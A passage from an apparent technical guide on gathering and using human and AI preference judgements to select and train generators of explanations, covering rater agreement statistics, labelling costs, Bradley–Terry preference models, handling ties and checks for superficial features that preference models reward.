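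Four candidates make six pairs, some more informative than others. Almost anyone can choose between A and D. Choosing between A and C is harder, and it matters more in best-of-n, because the candidates competing for first place will usually all look good. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited labelling budget produced better results when used on pairs to which the current preference model gave similar scores. But a model supplied the judgements in those experiments, and the researchers counted every pair equally against the budget. People take longer to judge close pairs and make more mistakes on them.

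A reasonable start is to draw half of the pairs at random and choose the other half for closeness. The random half keeps easy cases in the training data and shows how often the generator produces each kind of fault. The first round has no preference model to find close pairs, but disagreement between several language models can be used instead. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with each other on 93% of texts where language models agreed, but on only 60% where the models differed.

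When people's time is scarcer than computing power, they can also choose the best of more than two candidates, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends. The paper says that finding the best of N takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, the three rounds involve seven comparisons.

The program should randomise the order of the pairs and which candidate appears on the left. In some pairs, the better explanation should be the shorter one, as B is when paired with C, so that length alone doesn't predict the winner. Planting a few errors, for instance by changing "lower" to "higher" in A's sentence about the freezing point of brine, shows how often raters catch a subtle mistake. Since *EduPanel*'s experts missed more than half, missing one is not a good reason to dismiss a rater.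 To catch carelessness, Narang and colleagues put one question with an obvious answer in each batch of ten and discarded the batch if the rater got it wrong. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots, has no such control over its volunteers, and warns that some may vote without carefully reading both responses.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is misleading because raters who accept nearly everything will agree often by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

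α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no judgements with the same number of raters per item, Dₒ is the share of pairs of judgements on the same item that differ. To get Dₑ, put all the judgements into one pool, draw two at random and take the probability that they differ.

Suppose two raters judge ten explanations. Both accept five, both reject three, and they disagree on two, so Dₒ = 2/10 = 0.20. The pool has 12 acceptances and 8 rejections, which gives

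Dₑ = (2 × 12 × 8) / (20 × 19) = 0.505,

and α = 1 − 0.20/0.505 = 0.60.

Now suppose the generator improves. Both raters accept eight explanations and again disagree on two. Raw agreement is still 80%, but the pool has 18 acceptances and only 2 rejections, so Dₑ falls to 0.189 and α to −0.06. Alpha falls because the ratings vary very little, not because the raters have become careless. This happened in *TS-Skill* (2026), where expert reviewers accepted or rejected questions written by three language models. As the models got stronger, the share of questions that at least 80% of reviewers accepted rose from 87.9% to 97.1%, while alpha fell. It is therefore best to report alpha with raw agreement and the share of acceptances.

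In content analysis, researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Wiegreffe and colleagues' acceptability ratings fall far short of this. Low values are common in judgements of open-ended text, and the remedy depends on the cause. If raters write similar reasons but give different scores, the scale needs clearer descriptions. If they disagree mainly on close pairs, the sampling has worked as intended. If some noticed an error that others missed, an expert should judge the item. If one rater wants detail where another wants brevity, the instructions may not have described the reader well enough, or the raters may simply have different preferences.

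High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. Evaluators at every level preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. Alpha was 0.94 for this preference but only 0.49 for whether an answer contained factual errors. Experts found errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, and beginners found errors in 4. Agreement on the overall preference is therefore weak evidence that raters can spot errors, so calculating alpha separately for each question on the form is worthwhile.

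### More raters or more items

For training, judgements on new items are usually worth more than extra judgements on old ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter did almost as well with one judgement per candidate as with three. The same budget could have covered three times as many candidates with one judgement each, though they did not test this. The judgements should come from many people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves that when a model learns how individuals' preferences differ, a fixed group of raters leaves some error that more examples from the same people cannot remove.

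A test set needs more raters per item, because noise in the judgements can hide a small gain. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found by simulation that, for a fixed total number of ratings, comparisons between two models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for habits that each rater carries from item to item. On a dataset of toxic comments, this raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20. Few explanation projects can pay for that many, but three to five per test item is a reasonable minimum, with more where raters disagree.

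Extra raters help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 70% chance of choosing the better explanation and they judge independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But suppose only 40% of lay raters would choose B over C, because they don't know that C is false. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. One chemist would judge a pair like this more reliably than any number of lay raters.

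## What judgements cost compared with written explanations

A project can pay people to write explanations and train the language model to imitate them, instead of paying for judgements. Judging is usually cheaper than writing, but the saving depends on how long the texts are, how many people judge each one and how many questions the finished system will answer.

### Why judging usually costs less

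The clearest timings are for summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had the same worker do three tasks for each Reddit post. Choosing the better of two short summaries took 61.5 seconds on average, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds. Writing a comment on a summary's main fault took 182.5 seconds, only 13 seconds less than writing an ideal summary.

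Other projects also paid less to check explanations and similar texts than to have them written. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) paid crowdworkers $2.00 to write the rationales for one question, which took seven to ten minutes, and $0.30 to check one rationale, which took a minute. For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), doctors wrote test items at an average cost of $0.99 each, and verifying one cost $0.27.

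Using several raters can cancel the saving. For *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) paid $0.30 for each explanation of a commonsense answer and $0.30 for a batch of six ratings. But five people rated each explanation, so rating it cost about as much as writing it. Judging long texts is also expensive. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers about a document. At $15 an hour, that is $1.75, more than twice the cost of writing one of Scheurer and colleagues' summaries.

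Judgements are also easier to check. Ratings can be averaged and compared, but two good explanations may share hardly any words, so comparing them won't expose a careless writer. Brassard and colleagues repeated the first item at the end of each batch and ignored workers whose two ratings differed by more than one star out of five. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing chatbot users responses from two different models and using the difference between the models to estimate how reliable each user's choices are. Screening raters in advance takes more work. *ACORN* (2024), a dataset of rated explanations, tested 700 people, gave 201 of them a trial and kept 28.

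Raters don't have to write well, whereas many crowdworkers who write explanations do it badly. Brassard and colleagues report that one of them read 1,200 explanations from CoS-E and found only a small fraction acceptable. In their own dataset, 38% of the explanations initially averaged at least 3.5 stars. Inviting the best writers back at a higher rate raised that to 44%.

A generator trained on such references learns their faults. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the usual training objective also treats an invented fact as no worse than an unimportant choice between synonyms. Their raters gave the top score to 23% of the human-written reference summaries and 20% of the summaries from a model trained to imitate them. A model of the same size trained with human comparisons got the top score for 45% of its summaries.

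### A cost formula and a worked budget

The selection route costs

J·j + Q·[(n − 1)·g + n·s],

and the reference route costs

W·w + T.

Selection has a recurring cost because every question needs n − 1 extra candidates and n scores. The table defines the symbols and gives values for an example with short explanations. The example uses a 32-billion-parameter generator and an 8-billion-parameter preference model, with computing prices taken from the July 2026 rates for hosted models in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026).

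| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Number of judgements | 5,000 | Scheurer and colleagues' largest training set |
| j | Price of one judgement | $0.256 | 61.5 seconds at $15 an hour |
| W | Number of written explanations | 5,000 | Same as J |
| w | Price of writing one | $0.815 | 195.5 seconds at $15 an hour |
| T | Cost of training the generator | $50 | Assumption |
| g | Cost of generating one candidate | $0.000117 | Assumes 200 tokens read and 100 written |
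| s | Cost of scoring one candidate | $0.000015 | Assumes 300 tokens read |
| n | Candidates per question | 5 or 64 | Wiegreffe and colleagues used 5, Scheurer and colleagues 64 |
| Q | Questions the system answers | Unknown | |

The judgements cost $1,281. The written explanations cost $4,073, or $4,123 with training, so selection starts out $2,842 cheaper. The formula leaves out two costs. Fitting the preference model should cost about as much as T or less, and generating the 10,000 candidates for people to judge costs little more than a dollar.

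The extra sampling cancels the saving when

Q = (W·w + T − J·j) / [(n − 1)·g + n·s].

| | 5 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Generator at the listed price | 5.2 million questions | 341,000 questions |
| Generator 20 times as expensive | 301,000 questions | 19,000 questions |

The second row could apply to a much larger model, or to one that reasons at length before writing each explanation. A research project may never reach any of these figures, but a busy public service could answer 19,000 questions in a day.

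The cost of a judgement matters as much as the cost of computing. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid $0.20 for five yes-or-no judgements, which took their raters 35 to 39 seconds. At four cents each, the roughly 19,000 judgements for each task cost about $760. Collecting 5,000 comparisons between answers as long as CH-Wang and colleagues' would cost about $8,700, so selection would start at a financial loss.

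Developers can avoid the recurring cost of sampling and scoring many candidates per question by training the generator on selected ones. Suppose they draw 64 candidates for each of 10,000 questions and fine-tune the generator on the highest-scoring candidate for each. At the listed prices, sampling and scoring cost about $84 and training another $50. The trained generator needs only one sample per question, so the savings cover the $134 after about 16,000 questions. It may keep only part of the gain from selection, so people need to compare its single samples with the selected ones before developers switch to it.

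### What the same effort buys

The lower price of judgements is no advantage if a system learns less from them than from references. Scheurer and colleagues compared the two using GPT-3 models and up to 5,000 training examples. People judged the resulting summaries against new human-written ones.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, one sample | 22.5% |
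| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on summaries revised after written feedback | 31.3% |

The gap between the two fine-tuned models is small relative to the standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. Best-of-64 with a preference model trained on comparisons beat both, although it drew its candidates from the instruction-tuned model in the first row. The reference summaries were reasonably good, as people preferred them to the original Reddit summaries 72% of the time. At the measured speeds, collecting 5,000 comparisons would take about 85 hours and writing 5,000 summaries would take about 270. Selection can also add to the gain from written feedback. When Scheurer and colleagues applied best-of-64 to the model trained on revised summaries, people preferred the result to the human summary 50.8% of the time, in a separate evaluation.

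More recent work also favours combining written responses with comparisons. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between the two on four tasks. They trained the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. Below 1,000 examples, written responses alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures consisted mostly of comparisons. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter written worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters written.

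Comparisons alone worked poorly, particularly in mathematics, because the untrained generators seldom reasoned step by step. Spending less than 10% of the budget on written solutions largely fixed this. Current generators that already follow instructions may not need these solutions, so the threshold of 1,000 examples may not apply to them.

Raters who have already read two long answers can explain their choice in little extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters not only to choose an answer but also to mark the passages they liked and disliked and say why, which raised the time per pair from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained the generator to prefer the revisions. In human comparisons, this generator reached a chess-style Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a generator trained on the choices alone. The test used only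 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points.

Written reasons can improve preference models too. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a critique before choosing between two answers. A model can choose correctly half of the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique is good. The researchers had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons and used them to train a helper model that checked whether each new critique covered the right points. The resulting preference models beat ones trained on the choices alone across seven benchmarks. A project could therefore ask for detailed reasons on a fifth of its pairs instead of all of them.

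### When written explanations are the better purchase

Selection fails if the generator almost never produces a good candidate. If a share q of candidates is acceptable and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n is acceptable is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each candidate explanation has a 20% chance of being good, five candidates have a 67% chance of including at least one good one. If each has a 1% chance, five candidates have a 5% chance and 64 have a 47% chance, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. These figures assume that candidates are independent. The real chances are lower, because a generator that misinterprets a question tends to get it wrong repeatedly. When all the candidates are bad, judging them mostly trains the preference model to predict which failures people mind least. Written explanations can train the generator to produce something it isn't already producing.

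Written references can also be the better choice when experts have to do the judging. A specialist who must work out the right explanation before checking a candidate may need little more time to write it down. Checking can still be much cheaper, as the doctors' prices show, but not always. Raghavendra and colleagues cite published costs of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written response and $0.67 for a comparison.

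Written explanations can also serve as judgements if developers treat each one as better than the generator's own attempt. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), a preference model trained this way, without human comparisons, raised a small summarisation model's win rate from 24% to 33%. This works only if the written texts are better, which is doubtful for many crowd-written explanations.

Sometimes a few good examples in the prompt are enough. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote 115 explanations for their prompts, which would take a little over six hours and cost $94 at the writing speed in the worked budget. That is cheap enough to try before paying for thousands of judgements or references. Raters preferred the explanations GPT-3 wrote from these examples to those it wrote from crowd-written ones, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E questions and by 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI.

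### Judgements made by AI models

A language model can compare two candidates for much less money than a person can. Banerjee and colleagues had one model vote 32 times on each pair, with the order randomised, and took the majority. A labelled pair cost 1.0 cent for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the texts. They estimated that a human label cost $1.30, but based this on a project in which crowdworkers also conducted the conversations. The worked budget's 26 cents is a fairer price for a short comparison, and AI labels are still more than ten times cheaper than that.

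The researchers then trained three generators on human or AI-labelled data bought with the same budget. Most of the improvement from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then it levelled off. On helpfulness, the best human dataset beat the AI-labelled data for two of the three generators, but only with 10,000 pairs, at an estimated $13,000. On summaries, the best human dataset never matched the AI-labelled data. At 26 cents a pair, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $2,600, still far more than the AI-labelled data needed.

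This doesn't show that AI judgements are better than human ones, because the two kinds of data contained different texts as well as different labels, and another AI model judged which generator did better. Two of the researchers checked only 50 of that model's comparisons per task. The model agreed with them on 66% to 78% of these, while they agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries.

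Other studies also find that AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an AI judge and a native speaker of English, Korean or Chinese chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of the pairs that neither called a tie. Only one speaker per language took part, and each judged about 100 pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs and describes AI labels as a reliable reflection of human preferences. None of these studies tested explanations specifically.

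A labelling model's votes can be consistent and still biased. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, 92% of the votes on an average helpfulness pair went to the winner. But if a model favours long answers, all 32 votes will tend to favour them, and a preference model trained on the labels will learn to do the same. Randomising the order of the answers removes only the preference for whichever comes first. An AI judge may also accept the generator's false explanations if both models make the same error. But a judge with accurate information about the chemistry of road salt would reject candidate C, the hand-warmer explanation, which many lay raters would accept.

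A small number of human judgements can help correct such biases, depending on how they are combined with AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that simply mixing human and AI-labelled data was generally no better than using the better source alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) models the difference between human and AI preferences explicitly, and its method outperformed simple mixtures. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on 30% of a dataset's human labels, used it to label pairs and gave more weight to its more confident labels. A larger model trained on these labels did better than one trained on all the human labels.

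A small budget for judging explanations is sensibly spent on AI labels for most of the training pairs and human judgements for the test set and a sample of the training pairs. At the worked budget's rate, having three people judge each of 300 test pairs would cost about $230. Those judgements would also show how often the AI judge disagrees with the intended readers, and whether it disagrees mainly when one explanation is longer.

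## Fitting the preference model to the judgements

Training turns people's choices between candidate explanations into a score for each one. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests.

### From choices to scores

Suppose that explanations A and B have fixed qualities a and b, and that each rater sees these qualities plus some error of their own. The rater picks A when A's quality plus error comes out higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking A depends only on the difference in quality:

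P(A beats B) = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a − b))].

The last expression is the logistic function of a − b, written σ(a − b). It equals 0.5 when the two qualities are equal and approaches 1 as a − b grows. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give this derivation and note that normally distributed errors lead to a slightly different curve. The logistic version is easier to work with and tends to fit data better.

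The true qualities are unknown, so training uses the preference model's scores instead. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Suppose partway through training, A (the clear explanation of why salt melts ice) scores 1.2 and B (the terse one) scores 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69 of being chosen. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

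The gradient shows how the loss changes as each score changes. If p is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice, the gradient is −(1 − p) for the winner's score and +(1 − p) for the loser's. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so here it raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient has a magnitude of 0.31 for both scores. The table adds D, which only restates the question and scores −1.2.

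| Pair | Rater's choice | Probability of that choice | Loss | Pull on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| A and B | B | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| A and D | A | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| A and D | D | 0.08 | 2.49 | 0.92 |

Easy pairs soon have little effect on the model, but a careless wrong answer on an easy pair affects it more than any other comparison in the data. If 69% of raters prefer A to B, training settles on a score gap of about 0.8 between them. If all raters prefer A, the gap keeps growing until training stops. It is sensible to stop when the loss on held-out comparisons no longer falls.

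The original method needs many contests per competitor. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which ranked 130 models using an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. An explanation usually appears in only one comparison, or in none if it is new, so the preference model has to compute the score from the text. In the simplest version, a language model turns each question and explanation into a list of numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the feature lists of the two explanations in each comparison. The same weights score every explanation, so what the model learns from A and B about naming a cause also applies to an explanation of the tides.

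### What comparisons leave undetermined

Each predicted comparison depends only on the difference between the scores of two explanations of the same question. Adding 10 to the score of every explanation of the salt question, but not to the scores of the explanations of the tides, would therefore change no prediction. The comparisons determine the scores for each question only up to an added constant.

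This is harmless in best-of-n, which only ranks candidates for the same question, but it matters when the system withholds explanations that score below a cut-off. Suppose two false explanations of the tides score 3.1 and 2.8. A cut-off of 1 would let both through and block B, which is true. In practice, one set of weights scores every question, which limits how far the constants can drift, but the loss does not correct any drift that occurs.

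Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the constant by letting raters reject all of the candidates. Rejection gets a score of zero, and the probability of choosing A from a pair becomes

exp(a) / [1 + exp(a) + exp(b)].

With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the rater now has a 57% chance of picking A, a 26% chance of picking B and a 17% chance of picking neither. A positive score means that a rater would choose the explanation more often than reject it. The rating form described earlier already collects the data for this, since answering "no" to "Is the one you chose good enough to give?" amounts to choosing neither.

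Even when a score of zero is meaningful, it is not a safe cut-off if n, the number of samples per prompt, is large. Rho and Lee tested 1,000 film-review prompts, using a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. As n rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of bad texts selected with a positive score rose from 104 to 210. The highest of 32 scores is more likely to be an overestimate than a single score is. When they raised the cut-off along with n and sampled in two batches of 16, the number of these bad texts fell to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

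Another way to link the constants is to have raters compare explanations for different questions. Sun and colleagues found that training on such comparisons produced better preference models, especially when the candidates for each question were similar. But their labels came from an existing preference model, so the result doesn't show whether a person can sensibly judge an explanation of road salt to be better than one of the tides.

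### Binary, pairwise and listwise losses

Yes-or-no judgements need a binary loss, which compares each explanation's predicted probability of acceptance with the rater's verdict. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained their T5 and T0 filters this way. With this loss, a score of zero means a 50% chance of acceptance.

Comparisons can also be used with a binary loss by labelling the winner of each pair "yes" and the loser "no". In experiments covering more than 12,000 training runs, Sun and colleagues judged each model by the quality of its best-of-500 selections and found that the Bradley–Terry loss did better than the binary loss only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. People disagree about explanations so often that an error rate that low seems unlikely, so the binary loss is worth trying. However, the simulated raters mostly made mistakes on close pairs, while real raters also share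 biases, such as favouring longer explanations, that neither loss removes. A "yes" from a comparison also means only that the explanation beat its rival, so these labels don't provide a usable cut-off.

Some losses work on a whole list of candidates at once. Bailleux and colleagues compared several of them on explanations of SNLI questions, with five explanations per question in a fixed order of quality. Regression tries to predict each explanation's grade. RankNet adds up the loss over every pair in the list. ListNet turns the grades into one set of probabilities and the model's scores into another, and penalises the mismatch:

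loss = −Σ P(i) · log Q(i),

where P(i) is exp(grade of i) divided by the sum of exp(grade) over the list, and Q(i) is the same for the scores. ApproxNDCG approximates a measure from web search that gives the most weight to the top of the list.

The separation ratio in the table is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the true grades. A low ratio means the model scores good and bad explanations within a narrow range. The last column shows how many reinforcement learning steps a generator needed when trained on the scores.

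| Loss | Separation ratio | Rank correlation with the grades | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.089 | 0.51 | Never converged |
| Binary preference | 0.124 | 0.55 | 3,200 |
| RankNet | 0.341 | 0.68 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.523 | 0.72 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.92 | 1,000 |

Bailleux and colleagues describe the binary preference loss as a Bradley–Terry model, but their formula for RankNet is also the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over all ten pairs. The results in those two rows therefore probably differ because the models were trained on different pairs, not because of the form of the loss.

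Scores squeezed into a narrow range are a problem for reinforcement learning, which uses the size of each difference to decide how far to adjust the generator. On one question, regression gave the best explanation 0.51 and a nonsensical one 0.48, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. ListNet gave them 0.91 and 0.13. The narrow range doesn't affect best-of-n as long as the order is right. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the separation ratio tenfold without changing any selection.

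The order does matter, and ListNet was better at that too, agreeing with the intended order on 87% of 2,000 test pairs, compared with 76% for RankNet and 62% for regression. But four of the five quality levels came from templates. Every "fair" explanation of one kind reads "The premise supports the hypothesis", and a formula set the grades, adding 0.05 if the text mentions the label and 0.03 for words such as "because". A model can do very well by recognising the templates. That would also explain why the four largest models all ranked the explanations perfectly, which Bailleux and colleagues attribute to good data.

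The same caution applies to their end-to-end results. Reinforcement learning on the ranking scores produced explanations with an average quality of 4.1 out of 5, and 9% of them contained errors. This was slightly better than reranking, which had beaten direct generation. These results make listwise losses worth trying where raters have ranked whole sets of real candidates. A project with ordinary pairwise comparisons has no lists to train on and loses little by using the Bradley–Terry loss.

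### What to do with ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Discarding them is simple but can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers by a fixed set of rules and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after discarding ties.

The alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *OpenDeepThink* (2026) does when it ranks candidate solutions to programming problems. If a rater calls A and B a tie when their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.77, the average of 0.37 (the loss for a win by A) and 1.17 (the loss for a win by B). The gradient has magnitude 0.19 on each score, and following it lowers A's score and raises B's. This suits the rating form, which defines a tie as a case where the rater would accept a coin toss. A "cannot judge" answer doesn't indicate that the rater would accept one, so those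 answers should stay out of the training data.

### How much of the model to train

Developers can train every weight in the language model or freeze them all and fit only a small scoring layer on top. Freezing the weights takes much less computation. Each explanation passes through the language model once, which yields 4,096 features for a model such as LLaMA 7B, and fitting the scoring layer then takes minutes on an ordinary computer. This made it practical for Sun and colleagues to do their 12,000 runs. Developers can also quickly fit several scoring layers on different samples of the data and later use disagreement between them to guard against over-optimisation.

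A small layer trained on top of a frozen language model can only use what the model's features already capture. Those features probably capture fluency and topic well, but they may not separate "brine freezes at a lower temperature" from "brine freezes at a higher temperature". With full fine-tuning, the model can learn such distinctions, but with 5,000 comparisons it can also memorise the training set. A sensible order is to fit the small layer first, then fine-tune the whole model, and keep the fine-tuned version only if it does better on held-out questions. Starting from a public preference model instead of a plain language model may also help, since it has already been trained on far more judgements than an explanation project can afford.

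### Models that reason before they judge

A newer kind of preference model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This is useful for judging explanations because a model that first works out whether dissolving salt gives off heat is more likely to reject C, the hand-warmer explanation, than one that scores the text in a single pass.

Preference models do better on standard tests when they reason before judging. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to judge either immediately or after reasoning. It averaged 77.6% over three benchmarks when it judged immediately and 84.2% when it reasoned first. A hybrid that reasoned only when the quick verdict was uncertain scored 84.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens. But Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary scoring model of the same size, reached 83.2%. It was trained on 20 million annotations,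 while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples, so reasoning may help most in projects with few judgements. They also compared published models and found that scoring models did better on easy cases and reasoning models on hard ones.

Model size matters too. In *Think Twice* (2025), reasoning models outperformed scoring models only above 14 billion parameters, and one with 7 billion did worse than even the weaker scoring models. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that better training has since lowered that threshold.

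The main evidence on the other side comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges of various sizes to train story-writing generators. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but judges that answered directly trained better generators in seven of eight matched settings. In one experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better generator than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The language model that decided which stories were better also answered directly, which may have favoured the direct judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of the stories and chose those from generators trained by direct judges 42 times, which is too close to half to show which kind of judge trains better generators.

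Raychev and colleagues did not test best-of-n, and the reversal may not apply to it. Their generators changed throughout training, and their output became less like the texts that the judges had learned from. Best-of-5 picks from the same kind of text that raters saw, so accuracy on held-out pairs should be a better guide for it.

How the judge reports its verdict can matter more than whether it reasons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of the pairs tied. Best-of-4 selection using these scores achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. Some very easy pairs inflated both shares,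 and the advantage of direct comparison was less reliable with four candidates. A scoring layer hardly ever produces ties, because its output has many decimal places.

None of these studies used explanations. If a project can run a reasoning model on only some of the candidates, a reasonable design is to score all of them with an ordinary preference model and have the reasoning model compare the top two or three.

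### Checks on the fitted model

A preference model's score, such as 1.9, has no meaning by itself, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging the model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its effects in use.

Held-out accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the rater's choice gets the higher score. The test comparisons must come from questions that are not in the training set. If the training set compares explanation A with explanation D, and the test set compares A with explanation B, the model has already learned that A wins. With 300 test comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

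The ceiling on accuracy is below 100% because raters disagree. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, a model that always predicted the majority view would match a single rater between 75% and 85% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement is on pairs that split raters evenly, and the higher one if it is spread equally over every pair.

Pairwise accuracy also overstates how well a model chooses from a larger set. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for preference models, separately measures how often the best response outscores all the others. If a model is right in 80% of comparisons and its errors are independent, it ranks the best of four candidates first only 51% of the time. Correlations across a whole dataset are even more misleading. The scores from Landesberg's judge correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.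 Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

To measure how much of the accuracy comes from the explanation's text alone, developers train a second model without the question and answer, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did. The full model should clearly beat this explanation-only control. Preference models can do badly on this kind of test. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), researchers hid the question from a preference model choosing among 16 solutions to maths problems, and the average result fell by only 0.4 points. This may be partly because solutions often restate the problem, but explanations often do so too.

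A simpler test, which needs no second model, is to score A with its own question and with four unrelated ones, and check whether its own question gives the highest score. The result can mislead because the undetermined constant may be higher for one question than for another. *Poolwise* (2026) controls for this by also scoring the same fixed reply under every prompt. The true prompt won 94% to 97% of the time with the original responses, but beat random prompts no more often than chance with the fixed reply, so the scores depended on the match between prompt and response.

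Developers can check whether the model relies on length by computing its accuracy separately for pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10% and for pairs in which raters chose the shorter explanation. If a model is right 75% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on pairs of similar length, it has mostly learned to judge by length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a length penalty during training as one remedy. But too strong a penalty would favour B over A, even though A's extra length makes it useful to a beginner.

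The errors planted to check raters can also show whether the preference model's scores depend on content. These errors don't change length or style, so if the original doesn't score higher, the score doesn't reflect the change in meaning. Each planted error needs a harmless edit for comparison, such as "road" changed to "street", because a model that gives any edited text a lower score would otherwise pass. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" Adding "also known as The City of Love" to the correct answer, "Rome", lowered the score. When "also known as The Eternal City" was added instead, the score dipped and then partly recovered. If a preference model for explanations fails on planted errors, more comparisons from the same raters may not help, since the raters may have missed such errors themselves.

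A preference model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each explanation. Suppose that among held-out pairs with a score gap of about 0.8, raters choose the higher-scoring explanation 58% of the time instead of the predicted 69%. The model is overconfident on these pairs, and multiplying all its scores by 0.4 would correct those predictions. Rescaling doesn't change any best-of-n choice, but it matters if the system uses the probabilities, for instance to send close calls to a person.

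### Finding out what the model rewards

These checks test for faults that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find others. A language model is given two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one the preference model scored higher, and suggests specific features that might explain the difference. For each suggestion, a second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the preference model's score rises after the addition and falls after the removal.

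He and colleagues also used the results to train the model that makes the suggestions. For one preference model, this raised the share of suggestions that passed from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. More than half still failed, so a plausible account of what a preference model rewards is of little use until someone has tested it by running the edits.

From just 50 pairs scored by a preference model called RM-Mistral-7B, the method turned up six superficial features:

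- padding that repeats the same point
- polished or technical wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

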